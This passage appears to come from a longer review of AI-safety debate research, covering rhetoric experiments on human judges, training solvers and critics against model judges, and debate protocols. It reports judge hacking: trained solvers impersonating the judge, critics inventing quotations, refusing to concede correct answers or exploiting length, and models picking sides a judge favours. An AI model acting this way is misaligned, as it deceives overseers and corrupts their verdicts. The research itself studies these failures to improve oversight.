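People seem to have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the full story, which the judges had not read, and were told not to invent facts. Each side described the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal.

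The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which uses early information to colour how the judge sees what follows
- verbosity, which makes the speeches longer
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon, which makes an argument sound more expert without improving it

Half of the rewritten debates used the technique to help the side accusing the culprit, and half used it to help the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the truth.

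Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the verdicts would otherwise have split evenly, a side that used a technique would win 58.6% of the time, an advantage of about 60 Elo points.

The estimated effects of the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, which is unsurprising with only 80 judges planned per technique. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have come from judges responding sensibly to a fuller argument.

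Liu and colleagues had also screened the rewritten debates with six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and the same techniques might have less effect without that selection. But training against a model judge would similarly select arguments that sway a model, and this result suggests that some of them would work on people too.

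The experiment also gave the opponent no chance to answer the rhetoric. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so nobody told the judge that a choice was false or that a technical term meant nothing. Supporters of AI debate expect the opponent to point out such tricks. The 8.6-point effect comes from rhetoric that went unchallenged, and an alert opponent might reduce it.

Judges who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the rhetoric may protect people from it, but the researchers asked judges about the technique after the verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The jurors' ratings of prosecutors had the same problem.

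Judges were right only about half the time overall, so the truthful side had little advantage here to lose to rhetoric. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so these figures come from two different pairs of stories. The gap may reflect a strong preference for the first speaker, or one pair may have been harder.

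### Training a model against a weaker judge

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use. To find out whether models learn such techniques by themselves, researchers have to train them to win debates.

For an early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read, and the judge became more accurate. But the debaters could help the judge by quoting the stories, which is the easier case for debate.

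The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a harder test, because the judge could see the whole problem. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

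They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

- In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- In debate, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
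- In the third version, an answer key replaced the judge. This gave a rough ceiling on what the other two could achieve.

Outside the third version, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

(right approved × wrong rejected − wrong approved × right rejected) ÷ √(all approved × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

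Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's score is 0.69. If the solver then learns to exploit the judge, the judge might approve all 70 right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 69% to 97%, so training appears to be going very well, but the judge's score drops to 0.27 and the solver is no better at mathematics.

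In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's score and the solver's accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's score held up for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. At that peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline (72.6%) and the result with the answer key (77.3%).

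The two-point gain is small, and it looks more certain than it is because the calculation behind it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse after its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training there.

However, the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only about half of each batch of examples trained the model to solve problems. Slower learning could delay judge hacking by itself, so the critic may not be the only cause of the delay.

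In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers think solving the problems was the easier way to win. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, but it also happened in the baseline, and a written instruction to mislead is much easier to overcome than a habit of deception learned in training.

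### A weaker judge and one more reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver began exploiting this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more. With both, the solver became almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a critic. The solver's reply brought no benefit with the normal judge, whose score stayed reliable without it.

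This is some of the best evidence that debate can partly make up for a gap between debaters and judge. But the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after the solver's reply than when the critic had the last word.

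A further experiment supports the sceptics. The researchers trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its votes too erratic.

### When the critic exploits the judge

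A critic in this kind of debate wins whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm solutions that had no serious flaw. Early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it had learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Critics told to find the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way, so the critics' final behavior depended on the reward rather than the instructions.

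The critic won on almost every problem in the early runs because it wrote longer and longer attacks and the judge was biased towards length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

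Length may be just as useful to debaters when the judge is human. The AI systems that out-persuaded champion debaters lost their lead over coached experts when they were held to human speed and message length. That study measured changes of opinion, not errors, but it is a reason to expect word limits to matter for human judges too.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a model as judge, but their results seem to contradict those of Kenton and colleagues. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional terms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

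Kenton and colleagues point to several differences in the setup. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training began. To leave room for improvement, they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both the solver and the critic had a lot to learn.

These differences may matter, but the two studies agree more than they seem to. In both, the critic exploited the judge when there were no word limits. Kenton and colleagues got the more encouraging result only after noticing the problem and changing the rules.

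The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge approving only 10% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is still ten times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training continues to favour right solutions. A developer who wants only a better solver might tolerate this, but anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would be badly misled.

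### Choosing the best draft instead of training

Training debaters is expensive, so Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions on programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model scored the results. From these scores, the researchers calculated what would happen if either side submitted the highest-scoring of several drafts, as in the example of the magic words.

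On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the solver win more often but get fewer answers right, a small-scale form of judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and proof questions. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

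Choosing the best critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. If that holds up, developers might be able to leave the critic untrained, so it would never learn to exploit the judge. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

The two methods may give different results because picking from 50 drafts can find only tricks that a model already tries occasionally. Training can reinforce a habit that was extremely rare at first, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its method can't detect tricks that work across many questions. The results are also too noisy to show whether a better critic has a small effect.

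All these training studies used problems whose answers a computer can check, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong, but debate is meant for questions without an answer key. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI research on safety will include many tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed, and that the results could contain undetected errors even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

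### Whether the judge or the gap sets the damage

Judge hacking got worse in the Google experiments when the judge was weaker. This could be because a weaker judge makes more mistakes, whichever model is trying to exploit them, or because it is further behind the model it supervises. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the judge and the trained model independently.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this on a small scale, without debate. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on school mathematics problems. Different judges rewarded the models for answers that looked correct, across 12 pairings of model and judge.

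The smaller model could solve 33% of the test problems before this training. With three judges from the same family, it ended up as follows:

| Size of judge | Wrong answers the judge accepted, before and late in training | Model's accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% |

Even the largest of these judges accepted fluent but wrong solutions. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge approved the solution.

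Wang found evidence against the idea that the gap between a judge and the model it supervises determines how soon the damage occurs. In one comparison chosen in advance, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet it reached the same level of damage 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison gave a result in the same direction. Across all 12 pairings, the eventual damage was lower when the judge had started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

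This favours the view that the judge's own ability matters most, but 12 pairings were too few to rule out an effect from the gap. The judge's size didn't reliably predict the damage either, which varied widely among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families. Wang also tested almost no judges that were weaker than the model in training. The one judge smaller than its model could solve about as many problems as the model could, and it showed no sign of an effect from the gap.

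The distinction matters most for human judges, who won't improve as quickly as AI does. If the damage depends mainly on the judge, people who can resist today's debaters have a reasonable chance against later ones. If it depends on the gap, the same people will become easier to exploit with each new model. A more capable debater might also find weaknesses in the judge that earlier ones missed. None of these experiments trained debaters against a human judge.

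## Rules that make the two sides equal

Making the debaters equal can stop a skilled liar from beating a less skilled opponent, but it won't correct the judge's blind spots. An AI developer can start by using the same model for both sides. Courts can't give both sides the same lawyer, so they shift the burden of proof or pay for the weaker side to get help.

### One model, swapped sides

Self-play keeps the two debaters equally skilled as they improve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a small model from Meta that was trained by debating copies of itself. The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, a lead of about 270 Elo points. If only the dishonest side had gained that much skill, it could have cancelled most of the 290-point advantage that the honest side had in Michael and colleagues' debates. Because both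 sides gained it, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate.

Even when the two sides are equal, both can be bad at answering each other. In that study, the judge was right after 77% of debates and after 75% of pairs of one-sided cases, which were written without seeing the opposing arguments. Debates with one turn, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as debates with two.

A developer may prefer to use two different models, for example because two copies of one model would overlook the same evidence. The models can then debate each question twice, switching sides for the second debate, and the judge accepts an answer only if it wins both times. Suppose the models are Alice and Bob, and Alice is the better debater, so the right answer wins 95% of the time when she defends it and 60% when Bob does. If the two results are independent, the right answer wins both debates 57%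 of the time and the wrong answer wins both 2% of the time. The judge gives no verdict on the other 41% of questions, where the results are split, but is right on about 97% of the questions it decides.

But the two results may agree because the judge makes the same mistake both times, which swapping sides can't expose. When Carro and colleagues repeated debates about moral dilemmas with different models on each side, the judge picked the same answer about 85% of the time. They suspect the judge's own opinions played a substantial part.

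Speaking order also has to be balanced. If both sides write their speeches at the same time, the judge can read them in both orders. If they take turns, the second speech answers the first, so the debaters have to hold a new debate with the other side opening.

None of these rules helps when one side has a much harder job. The honest side has this problem when its opponent makes an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the debaters have to do as well.

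### Making honesty affordable

The rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) are meant to go beyond equality, letting the honest side win with a modest amount of computing even if its opponent has an unlimited amount. They use cross-examination, so the judge checks only the step of one debater's written work that the other disputes.

If Alice is honest, she does the task once and records it. Bob can't find a false step, however powerful he is, because there isn't one. If Alice is lying, an honest Bob does the task himself and looks for the first place where their records differ. The honest side never has to search through all the arguments the other might make. For a task of T steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to T × log T, so a million-step task would take about 20 million steps. In the 2018 theorem, the honest side's work could grow exponentially with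 the length of the question.

The judge's answers can also vary, as people's do. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because its methods are clearly flawed. She has to state how likely a person would be to agree with leaving it out, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of people look at the study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her, and otherwise Bob wins.

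Small errors in these percentages could add up over a long task, so the method limits how sensitive the conclusion can be to them. If shifting people's answers by 1 percentage point can shift the final result by at most K points, the number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even when K is 1, however, the published procedure requires roughly 20 million answers about the disputed step, so any practical version would have to use far fewer.

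A deeper limit is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough patience. A model that writes software would have to explain why every line works and answer every reasonable criticism in advance. Debates that break a claim into parts avoid the need to write all this out, but they make obfuscated arguments possible again. A presentation of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists this problem as future work, along with questions that people systematically get wrong.

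### Estimating where the flaw might be

In the older kind of debate, Bob loses if he can't say which part of Alice's argument is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give him an easier job. Alice is the "prover", who breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob is the "estimator", who only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The debate goes like this:

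1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they fit together. For example, he can say that exactly one of them is false.
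4. These figures imply a new probability for the claim above. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains by the size of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses by comparing Bob's probability with that verdict.

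Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a bridge will hold. Her argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can still defeat the argument without finding the flaw. He gives the main claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one subclaim is false, so each is 90% likely to be true. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She also gains nothing by calling his estimate for any subclaim too high or too low, because whichever one she picks will be true nine times in ten.

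Unfortunately, Bob can say the same about a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he is wrong about the bridge by 100 percentage points but wrong about each subclaim by only 10, and Alice has to catch him on a single subclaim.

The protocol therefore relies on a stability assumption. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if

error in the main claim ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim

When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. Many arguments from evidence are less sensitive to small errors and have a lower ρ. Suppose Alice says that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. To deny her claim, Bob must suppose that at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, the probability he assigns to each of the 60 must be off by 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4.

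The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. Bob's error can shrink by at most that factor when the claim is split, so the penalty at the end outweighs what he gained by lying. An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument will therefore come out ahead.

If Alice's only argument is unstable, Bob may defeat it even though it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The protocol needs stability to protect true claims from unfair rejection, but an honest Bob can resist false claims without it.

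A higher ρ would allow more delicate arguments but make training much slower, because each round divides the difference in reward between honesty and lying by ρ. With five rounds, a developer might need about 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal if ρ is 4, and about 100,000 if it is 10.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. More importantly, the mathematicians prove that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. They construct him with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The computing he needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

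The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an incorrect definition of stability. The paper includes advice for experiments with language models but no results from such experiments. One recommendation is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her latest strategy.

### Objecting that an argument is too delicate

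*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighted towards those that matter most, and the debate continues on that one. A person checks the final claim.

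Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim. If most of the studies are really against it, at least 17 of those 66 labels must be false, so a label picked at random from the 66 will be false more than a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, one false label could overturn the result, and Bob would have only a 1-in-50 chance of picking it. He can win by objecting that the argument is too delicate, without checking any studies.

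Sensitivity here is the same ρ as before. Li and colleagues identify it with "fractional block sensitivity", a quantity from complexity theory that Bob can calculate with a standard optimisation method. The calculation also tells him how often to pick each subclaim. If Alice's main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1-in-ρ chance of following the error at each round, so over d rounds

chance of catching Alice ≥ 1/ρ^d

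With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, a lying Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument always wins, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her if she loses once. About 290 repetitions would catch a liar 99% of the time. If there were 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 small claims.

This narrows the gap between the debaters more than giving them equal computing power does. Bob has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't have to know which of them are true, so he could fill the role while knowing far less than Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice lies.

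But repetition is risky if the person at the end makes mistakes. If that person wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 290 debates about 95% of the time. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the human answers are correct.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and seeing the answers. When every way of splitting the claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d answers to catch an error reliably. A long proof in which every step matters is therefore a poor fit for this kind of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the fuzzier ones.

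If arguments have to be this sturdy, the judge may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they try to use a single model instead. One of their methods applies when a few wrong human answers can't change the result. If at least 5% of the answers would have to be wrong to change it, a judge who checks 59 at random will find a wrong one about 95% of the time. The model also has to prove, in a series of exchanges, that it used those answers correctly.

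Using only one debater removes the gap between the two sides. But this can't cover every task, because the judge has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them. It also requires an exact description of the computation in advance, which nobody has for most questions that involve human judgement.

### Who should lose when nobody can prove anything

In the prover-estimator protocol, Bob wins if neither side can find the flaw in Alice's argument. Lawyers would call this a burden of proof on Alice. In a 1998 model of arbitration, the economist Hyun Song Shin concluded that the burden should fall on the party more likely to have evidence.

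Imagine a dispute between a company and a customer, each equally likely to be in the right. The company keeps good records, so it can prove its case 80% of the time when it is right. The customer can do so only 30% of the time. Neither can fake evidence. If neither proves anything, the customer is probably right, because the company would usually have had proof if the facts were on its side:

chance that the customer is right = 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

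An arbitrator who rules against the company in these cases will be wrong in 10% of all disputes. One who rules against the customer instead will be wrong in 35%. Ruling against the company makes up for the customer's poor records without giving the customer more evidence.

The arbitrator has to know which party is better informed, though, and in this example getting it backwards more than triples the errors. If two copies of a model have read the same document, neither is better informed, so there is no imbalance for the rule to correct. The rule makes more sense when the debaters have different roles. A model that has written a program or chosen how to split up an argument can show that its work is sound more easily than a critic can find a hidden fault.

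### Giving the weaker side more help

Courts can also give the weaker side more resources. The Bronx in New York City offers a good test because two organisations there defend people who can't afford a lawyer, and the court shift on which a case arrived largely determined which one received it. Their clients were therefore similar. The Bronx Defenders practise "holistic defence", in which lawyers work in teams with social workers and specialists in problems such as housing and immigration. The Legal Aid Society took a more traditional approach.

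A 2019 study by Anderson, Buenaventura and Heaton compared more than half a million cases over ten years. It found that holistic defence made clients 16% less likely to be sent to jail or prison and shortened expected sentences by 24%. Holistic defence had no clear effect on whether defendants were convicted, so the study provides little evidence about whether more resources would help a debater defend the right answer.

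The contrast is starker in civil courts because many people there have no lawyer. In an experiment published in 2001, Seron and colleagues randomly offered lawyers to poor tenants facing eviction in New York City's housing court. The court ruled against 22% of tenants who had a lawyer and 51% of those who didn't. By the same rough conversion used for criminal cases, that is an advantage of about 230 Elo points, three times the figure for murder convictions in Philadelphia.

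Nobody knows how many of those extra wins were correct. Seron and colleagues reported that lawyers helped tenants regardless of the merits of their cases. But landlords usually had lawyers already, so the experiment reduced a gap in representation.

Greiner and Pattanayak reported a very different result in 2012. Students at a Harvard legal clinic offered to represent people appealing over unemployment benefits, and a random draw decided who got an offer. The offers had no statistically significant effect on who won, and they delayed decisions. Many people who didn't get an offer found help elsewhere, which would hide some of the benefit of having a lawyer. The officials hearing the appeals also questioned the parties, so someone without a lawyer was less likely to leave out an important fact.

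The two experiments suggest that equal resources matter most when the opponent is already well represented and the judge mainly listens, which is the case in most AI debates. A developer can equalize resources much more cheaply than a court can, but has less reason to expect a large gain if the debaters are already copies of one model.

### Letting the debaters choose a side or agree

Assigning sides also creates an inequality, because models argue better for what they already believe. Letting debaters choose their sides would avoid this, but Carro and colleagues found that models often choose the side they expect the judge to like. When told that the judge held values opposed to their own view, such as support for vigilante justice, all four models chose to argue against their own view much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. If debaters could choose, both might therefore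 defend the side the judge already favors.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competition with collaboration. Two models that disagree look for the point that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, either can keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and decides.

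They tested this on 620 expert-level questions that one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. The table shows how often each method led to the right answer:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no discussion | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
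| Resolving the disagreement together | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Working together beat debate by 13 points on average. But a judge who trusted the better model would have done even better, provided it knew which model was better. Debate was slightly ahead in another test with stronger judges.

Cooperation doesn't make the two sides equal either. In the first pairing, GPT-4o gave up its answer at 86% of its opportunities and Claude at 46%, so the result depended heavily on whether Claude was right. On the hardest questions, Claude's confidence became a poor guide to its accuracy, and the pair's results dropped sharply.

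The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume both models are trying to find the truth, and warn that a pair may agree on something false. A dishonest model would only have to persuade its partner to get a false answer past that judge.

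## Rules that help the weaker judge

Two copies of the same model can argue equally well and still leave the judge unable to tell which is right. To help, a developer can add judges, let the judge ask questions or abstain, or limit what the debaters may say. Researchers have tested some of these rules in debates with known answers. Others come from courts, which rarely find out whether a verdict was correct.

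### Why more judges can help

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

With seven judges, the majority is right 87% of the time.

Now suppose the judges share a blind spot and all get the same 20% of questions wrong. Each judge is right on 87.5% of the other questions, and so is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is now right 77% of the time, and a majority of seven just under 80%. No panel, however large, can do better than 80%. A dishonest debater who steers more debates into the blind spot lowers that limit.

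Majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. In the science debates, people who started with a false belief were right 44% of the time afterwards. A majority of three such judges, voting independently, would be right 41% of the time.

### Panels of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports results from combining people's verdicts on those science debates. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes afterwards. With a simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

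Most of this 20-point rise comes from the debate, because the "before" and "after" figures are both for groups. Voting added much less. About 59% of individual judges were right after a debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups.

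The groups' accuracy also depended on their members' initial beliefs. After the debate, groups in which most people had started with a true belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for groups in which most had started with a false one.

Voting helped more in Khan and colleagues' story debates. Individual judges were right 88% of the time, and combining up to six verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. The test used only 47 questions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether voting corrected mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters.

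Discussion did not help people in the science debates. When 127 judges talked in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Other judges discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy rose by 3 points, which could easily be chance.

### Panels of models

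Carro and colleagues instructed each model in a panel to start with a true or a false belief, to control which view had the majority. They found that debate did not significantly improve accuracy with any panel, and that panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Requiring a consensus after the debate lowered the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, even when they were right. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, minority judges who were right abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to it only 8.6% of the time.

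Mixed panels of seven, which combined different models and gave them different personas, did better. The two figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't say which made the difference. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item.

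Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

independent votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. The same measure gave 5.8 for people, which may be one reason voting worked better for them in debates.

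*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another panel of ten models was worth 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the correct answer and had them grade other answers against it. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. None of these three studies had the panels judge a debate between opposing advocates, where the models' errors might overlap more or less.

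A developer can also ask one model for several verdicts and take the majority. Khan and colleagues found that doing this with three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but further verdicts added nothing.

### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues found that people who could question the debaters after each round about whatever was still unclear were no more accurate than people who only read a finished debate. Model judges became less accurate when a model questioned the debaters.

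Khan and colleagues' review of the wrong verdicts suggests why. The honest debater had chosen quotations badly in 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, but had failed to address the judge's questions in only 5%. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know that a better quotation exists, so can't ask for it. The same problem arose in consultancy, where in 74% of the wrong verdicts the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

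Another reply from a debater may be more useful than a question from the judge. In Google's mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver answer the critic partly made up for a weaker judge.

Trial judges also have to ask questions when neither side has a lawyer. In most American state civil courts, at least one side has no lawyer in more than three-quarters of cases. Reformers have urged judges in these courts to explain and simplify the procedure and to draw out the facts themselves.

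In *Judges in Lawyerless Courts*, Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues (2022) studied whether trial judges do this by observing hearings in three states on protective orders, which can forbid one person to contact another. NAPCO (2021), an association for court leaders, reports that the study covered 357 hearings before 11 judges.

Some states had done more than others to help people without lawyers, but their judges behaved much alike. They kept the procedure complicated, and they tightly controlled what evidence people could present. Some refused to explain things. According to NAPCO's *Developing an Updated Playbook for Adjudicating Self-Represented Litigants* (2021), they also relied heavily on the written petition and asked leading questions that shaped the testimony.

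One trial judge told Carpenter and colleagues it was "so hard just to be the referee" while also wanting to get involved. They blame unclear ethical rules, crowded schedules and the fact that only the people asking for an order got regular legal help. They conclude that judges won't take on the new role without formal requirements, feedback and lighter caseloads.

The study recorded how the judges behaved but not whether they decided correctly. It still points to a risk for AI debate, because a judge who asks leading questions may only hear more about a theory they already hold. Questions seem most useful for filling in a fact that one side forgot, as officials could do in the unemployment appeals where offers of free representation made no clear difference. Such questions correct a gap between the debaters, but a judge who can't follow the argument may not be able to follow the answer either.

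### Quotations the judge can trust

Verified quotations let a judge rely on part of what a debater says without trusting the debater. In the story debates, debaters marked each passage they were quoting. The software looked for an exact match in the story and labelled the quotation "verified" or "unverified", and judges were told to trust only verified ones. Because the software only matches text, a debater's skill at persuasion can't affect the label.

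Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations. Model judges were less reliable and sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite the instructions. Verifying quotations would also have been useful in the mathematics experiments, where the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking.

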